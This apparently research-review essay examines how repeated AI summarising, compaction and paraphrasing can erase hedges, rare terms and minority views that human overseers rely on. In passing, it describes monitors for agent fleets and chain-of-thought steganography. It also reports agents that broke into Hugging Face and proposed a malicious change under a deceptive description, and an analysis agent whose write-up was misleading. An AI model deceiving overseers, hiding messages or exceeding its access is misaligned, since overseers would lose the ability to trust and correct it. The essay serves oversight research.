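# Does repeated rewriting by AI models destroy information that oversight depends on?

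## What oversight reads and where models rewrite it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to keep an AI system's behavior acceptable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term broadly, for any mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The overseer may be a safety engineer at an AI company, a government inspector, or a programmer who has given a job to a coding tool. The European Union's AI Act treats oversight as a main safeguard and requires that overseers be able to spot anomalies, interpret outputs, guard against trusting the system too much, and override it.

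Overseers increasingly read text that a model has rewritten. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading developers now use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, even for safety evaluations, and warns that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. A report can be rewritten several times before anyone acts on it, and the rewrites may drop the words the overseer most needs, such as an unusual technical term, a note of doubt, a dissenting opinion or a standing instruction.

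### Models, agents and the records they leave

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. It produces answers, computer code and reports by adding one token at a time. Tokens are pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at once, which is around a million tokens for many of the larger recent models. What the model writes next depends only on the text in that window and what it learned in training.

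An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this software the harness and describes the agent as working in a loop in which it gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. The action might be running a command, editing a file or sending an email. Before acting, the model usually writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought. The reasoning, actions and results make up the transcript, which is the fullest record an overseer can have. The chain of thought is especially useful because it can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, although Mitchell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always reflect what drove the action.

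### Too much to read

One person can follow one agent for an hour, but companies now run agents by the thousand. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a team of 1,000 agents that worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An earlier team had produced about six billion tokens on the same task, and this one produced a third as many, or roughly two billion. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 100,000 hours to read that, or fifty years of full-time work, and much of it is code, which takes longer to read. A proof checker can confirm the theorem, but it can't show how the agents behaved along the way. For that, Anthropic relied on a monitor (a model or program that reads another model's output and flags problems), which reviewed every action.

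The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a similar system at OpenAI covered tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity and went to staff for review, and many of these were deliberate tests by employees. Reviewers therefore saw at most about one run in ten thousand.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says meaningful oversight includes watching agents in real time and overriding them where necessary. This is hard when agents work at superhuman speed and interact with agents of their own. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue," in which users who must keep approving an agent's next steps stop paying close attention to them.

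Investigators who arrive after the event have more time, but they face the same volume of text. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators spent six days with about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and had to have AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check closely. In one case, an agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, under an innocuous description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged it substantially misleading. The investigators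 found no specific evidence that the analysis agent had understated the matter on purpose. They also wrote that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help.

People can miss an agent's errors even when they have the full record of a small task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology firm supervise an agent doing tasks on the web. The participants could see every step, with screenshots and short summaries in between, and found the display wordy and repetitive. When the task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers later built a display organized around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, but their final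 accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent had been right. The groups were small, so the exact figures matter less than the dilemma the researchers describe, which is that a list detailed enough to expose an error is too long to check, while shortening it to a readable summary can hide the error.

### Three places where rewriting enters

A rewrite, or pass, is one step in which a model turns a text into a new text. Paraphrases, summaries and translations are all rewrites. A paraphrase is meant to change the wording but keep all the meaning. A summary is meant to be shorter, so it must leave something out. Rewrites form a chain when each one is made only from the output of the one before.

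The most familiar use of rewriting is in reports for human reviewers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looked for misuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A model first condensed each interaction, which could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. A model then read hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and wrote a report on the overall pattern. This second step was needed because some misuse is visible only across many interactions. One request to click a button could be ordinary software testing, while thousands of them may be a scheme to defraud advertisers. The report cited representative interactions, and reviewers opened the originals if the report seemed to show a violation. If the first step left out a harmful act, reviewers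 would have no reason to look for it unless another of Anthropic's safeguards caught it.

Agents also rewrite their own history. When an agent on a long job has nearly filled its context window, usually at 90 to 95 percent of the limit, the harness asks the model to summarize its work so far, discards the history and restarts the model from the summary (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). Engineers call this compaction. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, do it automatically, according to *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026). When Salle and colleagues set the limit at 160,000 tokens, which is low for current models, the OpenAI models they tested went through 15 to 28 compactions in an average run, with each new summary building on the last. The agent can reread its files on disk, but a rule that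 the user typed at the start, such as an order to delete no email without confirmation, may exist only in the discarded history, in which case it stays in effect only if every summary restates it.

Reasoning is the last place where models rewrite what oversight reads, and there rewriting can be a safety measure. A model could in principle use steganography, hiding a message in its chain of thought, for instance through its choice of synonyms, while the text looks ordinary to any reader. One defense is to have a second model paraphrase the reasoning before the first model continues from it. The paraphrase is meant to remove any hidden message while keeping the meaning, but it could also alter a number, a condition or an expression of doubt that the answer depends on.

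Paraphrased reasoning also reaches human readers for other reasons. The private version of METR's report quoted more than 100 raw passages from agents' chains of thought. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public version, and paraphrases replaced some of the rest. METR put the paraphrases in curly brackets and added another mark wherever it was unsure what the original meant. Such marks, which text rewritten by a model seldom carries, show readers which wording is not the original.

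### Rewriting and model collapse

People often mention repeated rewriting together with "model collapse," and the two are easy to confuse, but rewriting changes the text without changing the model. In one example of rewriting from *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a small open model translated a news sentence from English into Thai and back 100 times. The sentence was originally about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell from the vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds, a bus had received the fine. After fifty, the bus had received compensation instead, and after a hundred, a small car had.

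Model collapse is a change in the models themselves. It happens when developers train a model on text that earlier models wrote, train another on that model's output, and so on. Mohamed and colleagues, citing work by Shumailov and others, describe the result as a systematic erosion of the "long tail," the rare material in the original data. Repeated rewriting may also lose rare material first, but it calls for a different remedy. A chain of rewrites can only lose information about its source, but the source usually still exists, and an overseer with access to it can check it. Retraining damages what a model can produce on any subject, and rereading one document does not repair that. Because retraining changes the model, an experiment on it gives no estimate of how much an unchanged model will drop from an incident report.

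### What a lost word can change

Suppose that a company's overseer is due to receive this incident report, which is invented:

> At 02:14 an agent clearing out test data deleted 312 rows from the escrow replica. The rows appear to be duplicates, because a check of 40 found a copy of each elsewhere. Three of the four reviewers blame an old configuration file that pointed the agent at the wrong database. The fourth points out that the agent opened the audit-log settings two minutes earlier, and thinks it may have known what it was deleting.

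A model shortens it before it arrives:

> An agent deleted 312 duplicate rows from a backup database overnight. Reviewers traced the deletion to an outdated configuration file.

The overseer reads this, asks someone to fix the file, and moves on.

A company might use the rare term "escrow replica" for the copy of its records that it holds for a regulator and must not alter. "Backup database" is more common and roughly right, but a deletion from the regulator's copy may have to go to the lawyers the same morning, whereas an engineer would handle a deletion from a backup as routine work.

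A hedge is a word or phrase that limits how certain or how general a claim is. Here the hedges are "appear to be" and the statement that someone checked only 40 rows. Without these hedges, readers assume the other 272 rows were verified too and don't examine them.

The fourth reviewer holds a minority view, meaning an opinion, finding or line of reasoning that few of the sources share. This reviewer may well be wrong, since three colleagues looked at the same events and saw a simple mistake. But acting on the majority's explanation means correcting a file, while acting on the fourth reviewer's means suspending the agent and securing its logs before anything can change them. An overseer who never hears of the suspicion cannot decide whether it warrants that response.

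The summary did not have to lose these things to be short. It has twenty words, and so does this one:

> An agent deleted rows, apparently duplicates, from the escrow replica. Three reviewers blame an old configuration file; one suspects intent.

The summary leaves out the time, the number of rows, the size of the check and the audit-log settings, but the overseer can ask for them because what remains gives a reason to. A summary is meant to leave out detail, so counting omissions tells us little about harm until someone has identified which details could change a decision. The standard for a paraphrase is stricter, because any loss of meaning is an error.

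Whoever sets up the summarizing model can tell it which details to keep, if they know them in advance. Sumers and colleagues gave their model a description of the harms to look for, and told it to also flag clearly harmful use that the description did not cover. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the description did not include. So a detail nobody specifically asked for can reach a human reader, but we can't tell from one success how many others were lost.

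## What theory predicts about repeated rewriting

Information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much one message reveals about another, can set a limit on how much of a source survives a chain of rewrites. The limit is exact, but it doesn't determine how fast information is lost or what replaces it. Other theoretical models address the speed and direction of these changes, but they rest on assumptions that language models only partly meet.

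### Why a chain cannot recover what it has dropped

Let S be the source and S₁, S₂, … Sₙ the successive rewrites. Because each rewrite draws only on the last one, plus whatever randomness the model uses in picking words, mathematicians would call the series a Markov chain. The mutual information I(S; Sₙ) is the average amount by which reading Sₙ reduces a reader's uncertainty about S. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. The data processing inequality is the theorem that, in a Markov chain,

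I(S; S₁) ≥ I(S; S₂) ≥ … ≥ I(S; Sₙ).

The invented incident report shows why. After a first summary has changed "escrow replica" to "backup database," a second model might still guess "escrow replica." But it would be just as likely to guess that if the agent had really deleted rows from an ordinary backup, because it would have received the same summary. The guess therefore gives the overseer no evidence about which database lost the rows.

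*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to agents that pass each other messages, and adds an argument that needs little mathematics. Anyone who has the full context could write the message and then act on it as its recipient would, so the best possible decision from the full context is at least as good as the best possible from the message. This assumes a reader who can use everything in the text. A busy overseer may not be able to, and so may decide better from a good summary, even though it contains less information.

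The inequality guarantees only that information about the source does not increase. *Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about chains of summaries by people and models. Predicting a steady loss requires further assumptions. If a model translated a report so exactly that a reader could reconstruct the original word for word, no information would be lost, even after a hundred more such translations. A chain could also lose half its information in the first pass and none afterward.

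A later step can restore lost material if it uses the source or another record of the same events, because the series is then no longer a Markov chain. The other record might be a log file, a witness's account or a separate summary of the source. A model trained on the source may also retain part of it.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much access to the full record helps. Eight agents in turn each played one round of a small text game with hidden rules, then left a note of at most 300 characters for the next player. In the ordinary chain, each agent wrote its note from only the previous note and its own round. In a variant, each agent could also read the full record of all earlier rounds when writing its note, but the next player still received at most 300 characters. Liu compared both with a single agent that played all eight rounds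 and remembered everything. On the ten games where the ordinary chain fell furthest behind that agent, the variant recovered 70 percent of the shortfall for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

These notes are more than rewrites, since each player adds its own observations. But the length limit was the same in both chains, so the improvement came from what the writers could read. Instructions had much less effect, and asking GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note, or to keep a list of what was confirmed and what was still open, barely changed its scores.

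### How quickly a hedge fades

A small example gives the loss a speed. Suppose that at each pass a rewriter drops the hedge from a hedged claim with probability 0.2, and adds a hedge to an unhedged claim with probability 0.02. The rates are invented. If pₙ is the probability that a claim carries a hedge after n passes, then

pₙ₊₁ = 0.8pₙ + 0.02(1 − pₙ) = 0.02 + 0.78pₙ.

The table follows two claims, one hedged in the source and one not. The last column shows how much information the final text still has about whether the source claim was hedged, assuming half the claims in the source were.

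| Passes | Chance of a hedge, if the source had one | Chance of a hedge, if it had none | Gap | Information left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With repeated rewriting, the chance that a claim carries a hedge approaches 0.02/(0.02 + 0.2), or about 0.09, whether or not the source hedged it. At that level, the rewriter adds as many hedges as it removes. After n passes, the chance is still higher for claims the source hedged than for those it didn't, by 0.78 to the power n.

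Claims that arrive without a hedge are the main problem for an overseer. After one pass, there is an 83 percent chance that such a claim was also unhedged in the source. After ten passes, the chance is only 52 percent, but the sentence looks the same. A hedge that does arrive is better evidence of what the source said. The chance that the source had it is 98 percent after one pass and 67 percent after ten.

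Strong data processing inequalities give a general rule for this kind of shrinkage. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys results of the form I(S; Sₙ) ≤ η · I(S; Sₙ₋₁), where η is a contraction coefficient that depends on the rewriter. If η is below 1 and stays the same at every pass, the information falls at least as fast as η to the power n. The easiest coefficient to compute is Dobrushin's, which is the largest difference between any two inputs' probabilities of producing an output in the same set. The hedge rewriter has only two inputs, which produce a hedge with probabilities 0.80 and 0.02, so its Dobrushin coefficient is 0.78. The coefficient for mutual information is never larger than Dobrushin's and is usually smaller, which is why the table shows 0.10 bits after five passes, while the upper bound from Dobrushin's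 coefficient is 0.29.

The guarantee no longer holds if there is any pair of inputs that the rewriter never confuses. For example, a competent model will not turn a report of a fire into something that could equally have come from a report of a payroll error. Its Dobrushin coefficient is then 1, as is its coefficient for mutual information, and both remain 1 when raised to any power. For whole documents, therefore, the strong inequalities do not imply any loss, and a chain of rewrites may preserve the subject of a report indefinitely. They do imply loss where each pass can blur a distinction, such as the one between "are duplicates" and "appear to be duplicates."

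Liu's notes allow a rough check of how well two fixed rates describe a real chain. When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule of the game correctly, the next note also did in 89 percent of cases, which gives a loss rate of 11 percent. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next in 14 percent of cases. With these rates, the formula for the hedge example gives a limit of 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56 percent of the rules. The notes leveled off at about 50 percent, which is close for such a crude model. However, the additions here came from fresh play, whereas a rewriter that adds a hedge has no new evidence for it.

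Assuming two fixed rates can also give badly wrong predictions. Suppose the rewriter always keeps half of the hedges, perhaps because their sentences make no sense without them, and drops each of the others with probability 0.4 on each pass. The first pass again removes a fifth of all hedges. Ignoring additions, about half of the hedges remain after ten passes, whereas a uniform drop rate of 0.2 would leave 11 percent. An overseer who knows only the loss from a single pass can't tell which of these outcomes to expect.

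### Why repeated points survive

Points that a source repeats are more likely to survive rewriting, even if the rewriter has no preference for them. Suppose each mention of a point survives a pass with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A point made once then survives 60 percent of the time, while a point made six times survives 99.6 percent of the time, because it disappears only if all six mentions do (a probability of 0.4 to the sixth power). A summary of many reviews will therefore tend to keep what most reviewers wrote and lose what only one noticed, even if the summarizer never judged that reviewer to be wrong.

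A summary usually merges repeated mentions of a point into one, so each later pass is as likely to drop that point as one made only once. After two passes, the repeated point survives about 60 percent of the time, against 36 percent for the point made once. Both percentages then fall at the same rate, so the repeated point remains more likely to survive, but a long chain of rewrites can lose it too.

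The independence assumption fails whenever a single rule determines whether several mentions are kept. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026), which examines the software around AI agents, describes the loss at each stage as "not random" because it depends on how the rule for cutting text interacts with the shape of the data. If the software drops the oldest messages and all six mentions are in them, all six are lost. If a rewriter leaves out a whole topic 30 percent of the time and otherwise keeps each mention independently with probability 6/7, a single mention still survives 60 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of six survives is now only about 70 percent.

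The rewriter's instructions or training can also favor the rare point. A model told to report any sign of sabotage may keep one sentence about audit-log settings and drop a dozen about routine cleanup. Surprising details may stand out even without such an instruction. The repetition example therefore describes what happens by default, when nothing in the rewriter's instructions or training marks the rare point as important.

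### Drift toward what the rewriter expects

The hedge example assumes its two rates. Research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous one's output, offers an explanation of where such rates come from. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes how a language changes as it passes down a line of speakers. Each learner hears some utterances, settles on a language that could have produced them, and speaks it to the next learner. The learners follow Bayes' rule. They start with a prior, the probability of each possible language before they hear anything, and combine it with what they hear to get a posterior, the updated probabilities. The prior covers everything that makes a language easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits.

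Suppose each learner samples from the posterior, meaning that it picks a language at random in proportion to the posterior probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chain then converges on the prior. After enough generations, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, regardless of what the first speaker spoke. The amount that each learner hears affects only how long this takes. The first speaker's utterances enter the chain once, while the prior influences the choice of every learner. (The proof requires that the chain can get from any language to any other, and that it does not move in a strict cycle.)

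With only two languages, the mathematics is the same as in the hedge example. The two switching rates determine the limit. Rates of 0.02 and 0.2 give a limit of 0.09, and the distance from that limit is multiplied by 0.78 each generation. If a rewriter behaved like these learners, the final share of hedged claims would match the share in its prior, meaning its assumptions about incident reports before reading anything. The chain would eventually produce a sample from that prior.

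Learners who always pick the likeliest language can do worse than samplers, because a slight preference in their prior can have the effect of a strong one. Suppose two languages agree on half of the things a speaker might talk about, speakers make an error 5 percent of the time, and each learner hears one utterance. If the prior favors the first language by 51 to 49, a chain of samplers ends up speaking it 51 percent of the time. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, a chain of learners who pick the likeliest language ends up speaking it 95 percent of the time, and the result is the same for any prior from just over 50 percent to just under 95. In simulations with such learners, only the favored type of language appeared when each generation passed on one or two examples, but other types began to survive at three.

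This suggests that repeated rewriting could remove nearly all hedges if the model has a slight bias toward unhedged statements and always chooses its most likely wording. Very short summaries would make the loss worse because they give the next rewriter little evidence to counteract that bias.

People seem to drift as the theory predicts. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, found that chains of people who learned mathematical functions from one another converged on the learners' biases. For language models the evidence is mixed. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used such chains to infer models' priors, but cautioned that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. In one task, a model is given the number of heads in ten coin flips and predicts the number in a hundred. The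 experimenter uses the prediction to simulate ten new flips, and the cycle repeats. The chains ended at all heads or all tails, as they would if the model's prior were that every coin is completely biased.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a simpler explanation. A model that repeats the observed proportion will sooner or later be shown ten heads or ten tails, predict a hundred of the same, and keep repeating that result. The apparent belief about coins is then an effect of the procedure, a "false prior." They tested for this by varying the starting point, which should not affect where a true sampler ends up. GPT-4o-mini failed on the coin task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed. Every model passed on a task about life expectancy. These are old models, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model that samples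 on one task will sample on others.

Rewriting departs further from the theory than coin-flipping does, because a rewriter can see and copy the whole text. On most points, the evidence therefore outweighs any prior. Drift should be strongest where the instructions leave the choice open, for instance between a rare term and a common near-synonym, or between keeping "appear to be" and cutting it for brevity. Griffiths and Kalish also assume that all the learners are alike, but a reporting line that passes text through different models with different instructions has no single prior to converge on.

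### Where the loss can stop

A chain of rewrites can also settle into a stable pattern before it has lost the information about its source. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes paraphrasing in terms from dynamical systems, the study of operations applied repeatedly to their own results. A fixed point is a text that the rewriter returns unchanged. A limit cycle is a set of texts that recur in order, such as the two-step cycles found in experiments. Both are attractors, which means that the process moves toward them from a range of starting points, called the attractor's basin.

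Once a chain reaches a fixed point, further passes remove nothing more from the text. In a cycle, anything that every version contains is also preserved. Summarizing can lead to a fixed point because a model told to write at most a hundred words may have to cut nine-tenths of a report on the first pass but nothing on the second.

How much information remains depends on how many sources lead to the same fixed point. A thousand equally likely reports take about ten bits to tell apart. If each report leads to its own fixed point, the chain preserves all ten bits, even though every word may have changed. If the reports lead in equal numbers to ten fixed points, only about 3.3 bits remain, enough to identify which group a report belonged to but not which report it was. The data processing inequality permits both outcomes.

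Whether a chain of rewrites settles depends partly on how the model picks its words. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, treat each possible sentence as a state and the rewriter as a set of probabilities for moving between states. If these probabilities have an equilibrium, the chain never moves further from it, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. But the chain may not reach it, either because the chain cycles or because there are several separate sets of sentences that a chain can enter but not leave. When the models always chose the likeliest next token, their chains usually fell into a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. With random sampling, about two-thirds or more of GPT-4o-mini's chains still produced sentences between passes 451 and 500 that they had not produced before.

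*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser idea of an attractor that can apply even when the wording keeps changing. Perez and colleagues track one measurable property of a text, such as length or toxicity, and fit a straight line that predicts its value at the end of a chain from its value at the start. If the line has intercept a and slope b, with b between 0 and 1, the attractor's position is a/(1 − b) and its strength is 1 − b. At a strength of 0, differences between the original texts persist in full, and at a strength of 1 they vanish. The hedge example fits this form, with position 0.09 and strength 0.22 per pass. Perez and colleagues found weaker attractors when they asked models to rephrase a text without changing its meaning than when they asked for a continuation or a new text inspired by it. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, where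 most rewriting is closer to rephrasing.

Their approach doesn't assume that models have priors as people do, but it fits a straight line, which allows only one attractor. With two of the Llama models, the texts gathered around two separate levels of positive sentiment. A stable average also doesn't show that the content is preserved. A report can lose the name of the database in the first pass and still keep its length and tone through fifty more. All the original facts may also survive in a chain whose wording never stops changing.

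## Experiments that rewrite the same text many times

Perez and colleagues trace the design of rewriting-chain experiments to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 described passing a story from person to person, with each one reproducing the version they had received. The stories grew simpler and their meaning shifted. To do the same with models, a researcher gives a model a text and an instruction, gives the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeats.

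Perez and colleagues ran such chains for 50 passes on six models, the newest of them GPT-4o-mini, starting from 20 texts written by people. They found that a single pass reveals little about the effects of many. The reading difficulty of a text changed little after one pass but sharply by the end of the chain. When the task was to write something new inspired by the text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first pass but more toxic after nine. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B made them longer. These measures do not show whether the facts in a text survive, which later experiments set out to test.

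### Translation out of English and back

Mohamed and colleagues took 150 short documents from each of three collections (news articles, book summaries and film scripts) and had a model translate each document into another language and back into English 100 times, for a total of 200 passes. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both small. To score a version, a stronger model split it into separate factual statements and checked each one against the original. The score is the share of statements that the original supports, so it falls when a translation introduces an error but not when it leaves something out.

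The drop in score depended heavily on the language. Translating the news articles through French lowered the score by an average of 0.004 a round with Llama and 0.007 with Mistral, while translating them through Thai lowered it by 0.018 and 0.038. German and Dutch did about as well as French or slightly worse, and Vietnamese and Chinese fell between those languages and Thai. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less text in the languages that did worst.

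These averages cannot be steady losses over a whole chain, because the score starts at 1, can't go below 0, and would reach 0 by round 27 if it lost 0.038 a round. They are more useful for ranking the languages than for predicting how much of a document will be left after a given number of rounds.

Chains that went through several languages in each round show more clearly when the information was lost. In the hardest version, Llama and Mistral translated each document into French, Thai, Chinese and German, in an order that changed each round, and then back into English. After ten rounds, or fifty passes, the original supported only about 5 percent of the statements in the text. After a hundred rounds it supported 4 percent, because there were almost no supported statements left to lose.

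After Llama had translated the story into Thai and back twice, the lorry driver was still recognizable, but the slabs had become a single stone slab, and a written-off car worth £50,000 had become a damaged car worth "up to" that amount. By round ten, the driver had become a bus, and the £50,000 had become the amount of the fine, in dollars. After a hundred rounds, the text still contained the figure 50,000, but as a payment that the original never mentioned. An overseer who checked only whether the key number had survived would have found nothing wrong.

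Using two models in one chain did not reliably reduce the errors. Chains that switched at random between Llama and Mistral lost 0.035 a round when translating through Thai, nearly as much as Mistral alone and about twice as much as Llama alone. They did no better than Mistral alone when translating through French. One weak model may therefore cause much of the damage in a reporting line that passes text through several models.

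Overseers are more likely to see text that a model has rephrased within English. Mohamed and colleagues tested this on 30 news texts, again for 100 passes, and told the models to preserve the full meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the original. Facts were lost more steadily, and the loss was continuing at pass 100 with no clear sign of leveling off. Llama kept the most, followed by Mistral. A chain that mixed the two did worse, and adding a third small model, Gemma 2 9B, made it worse still.

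### Paraphrases that settle into a cycle

Wang and colleagues got a different result from what looks like the same task. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. The paraphrases soon began to alternate between two versions, each resembling the one from two passes before. In one chain, GPT-4o-mini reworded a sentence about the filibuster, the delaying tactic in the US Senate. The seventh paraphrase called it a "safeguard" that keeps a majority from "dominating" the minority. The eighth called it a "protection" against "overpowering" the minority, and the ninth returned to the earlier words.

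To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two passes earlier. They used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average distance, so a chain that repeated exactly every two passes would score 1. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.86 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, while Llama 3 70B had a relatively weak cycle, at 0.60. An ordinary paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68, which would be a score of 0.32.

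The paraphrases' similarity in meaning to the original fell at the first pass and then stayed nearly level for most models. The measure compares numerical representations of whole texts, so it can miss a small change of fact. In one of the longer samples, a patriotic paragraph about Australia, the writer says that goods originally made all over the world are now made there. The first paraphrase says only that they are "available" there, and none of the next six restored the claim about manufacturing. Elsewhere in the paragraph, the paraphrases switched back and forth between "stunning" and "breathtaking" landscapes.

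The cycles were hard to break. They persisted when Wang and colleagues alternated among four models, picked one of four prompts at random for each pass, or replaced 5 percent of the words with synonyms after every pass. They also persisted when the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, almost to the point where the output stopped making sense. Moving words around within the text weakened the cycles more, lowering one periodicity score from 0.77 to 0.62. When the prompt included the last two versions and asked for something different from both, the rewrites settled into a cycle of three versions.

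The design favors convergence because the model wrote ten candidate paraphrases at each pass, and only the one it assigned the highest probability went on to the next. This removes most of the unusual wordings that might have led a chain to new text. Wang and colleagues found that picking a candidate at random weakened the cycles with little loss of meaning. Picking the least probable candidate weakened them more, but the text then drifted further from the original. Rewrites from software that takes the first output a model gives should therefore cycle less regularly than these chains did. Geng and colleagues similarly found that their chains repeated themselves quickly only when the models always chose the most likely token.

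### Summaries and requests for the important parts

Summarizing adds omissions to the errors that come with rewording. Acharjee and colleagues passed more than 200 paragraphs of news, law, medicine, science and encyclopedia text through chains of five summarizers, each a person or a model. Each summarizer wrote a summary of 50 to 60 words and passed it on. Because the length is fixed, most of the shortening happens in the first step. If the source has 200 words, the first summarizer has to cut about 145. The second receives about 55 words and has to write about 55, so the task is really a paraphrase. Four of the five steps therefore test how well a short text survives rewording, and are weak evidence of how much a long text loses when it is shortened repeatedly.

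The chains of models stayed closer to the source than the chains of people. Acharjee and colleagues used a separate program to estimate how likely it was that the final summary followed logically from the source. The average was 0.46 for people and between 0.66 and 0.82 for the five models. A related measure of unsupported content, averaged over the whole chain, was 0.54 for people and between 0.18 and 0.34 for the models. People also changed the text more at each step.

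This result needs some caution. Acharjee and colleagues conclude that the model chains drifted most, but their own table of results contradicts this. They also list using only one model as a limitation, although the table covers five. The models did score better on most measures in the table, but this mainly means that they invented less, since a summary can follow entirely from its source and still omit a sentence an overseer needed. Two-step chains that paired a person with a model also scored well, at 0.80 and 0.82, but they had three fewer steps where errors could enter.

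Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, followed individual details through much longer chains. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 items in it, including names, dates, sums, survey percentages, quotations and hedges. In each of 100 separate runs, Gemini 3.0 Flash passed the story along for 100 steps, with instructions at each step to share "the important parts" with the next agent. By the end, the text had shrunk to about 50 words and contained an average of about nine of the 26 items (34 percent). Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps.

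The outline of the story survived. The city's name survived every run, while dates survived 35 percent of the time and the council's 6–3 vote 30 percent. Percentages, quotations and hedges typically disappeared within one to three steps. A last step that asked the model to present the information to a human reader restored none of the lost details, as the data processing inequality would suggest. Readers rated the final text as more credible and polished than the original, but they remembered the facts less well.

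These losses depend a lot on the instruction. It sets no word limit, but unlike an instruction to preserve the full meaning, it encourages the model to leave something out at every step. The survival rates also come from a single invented article, so they shouldn't be applied to other kinds of text, such as an incident report, where a model might treat a date as more important. Still, agents often pass findings to other agents under similar instructions, without anyone intending the next agent to receive only a quarter of the text.

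### Doubt along the chain

In the invented hedge example, the final share of hedged claims depended on the rewriter's habits and hardly at all on the source. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran a similar experiment with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but in tones from tentative speculation to absolute certainty. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, the hedged versions had become more assertive and the assertive ones less so, and their average scores were all within 0.6 of one another, at around 4.4. Texts that began as assertive still ended slightly higher on average than hedged ones, at 4.54 compared with 4.29, but that gap is probably too small to be useful to a reader.

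The same movement toward the middle appears in Wang and colleagues' paragraph about Australia. By the fourth paraphrase, the claim that it is the best country in the world had become a claim that people often view it as one of the best, even though there was no new evidence against the original claim. An overseer who finds a hedge at the end of a chain of rewrites therefore can't be sure that the source contained one.

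Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that repeated paraphrasing shifted sentences mostly toward greater certainty. They had five models paraphrase single sentences five times in a row, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, which are small models sold for routine work. A separate model then judged whether each version expressed more or less certainty than the original. Nearly all the change in findings from scientific papers came in the first pass, but in sentences from chest X-ray reports the change kept growing with later passes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the X-ray sentences more certain after one pass and 40 percent after five. The share that became less certain barely changed for any of the models.

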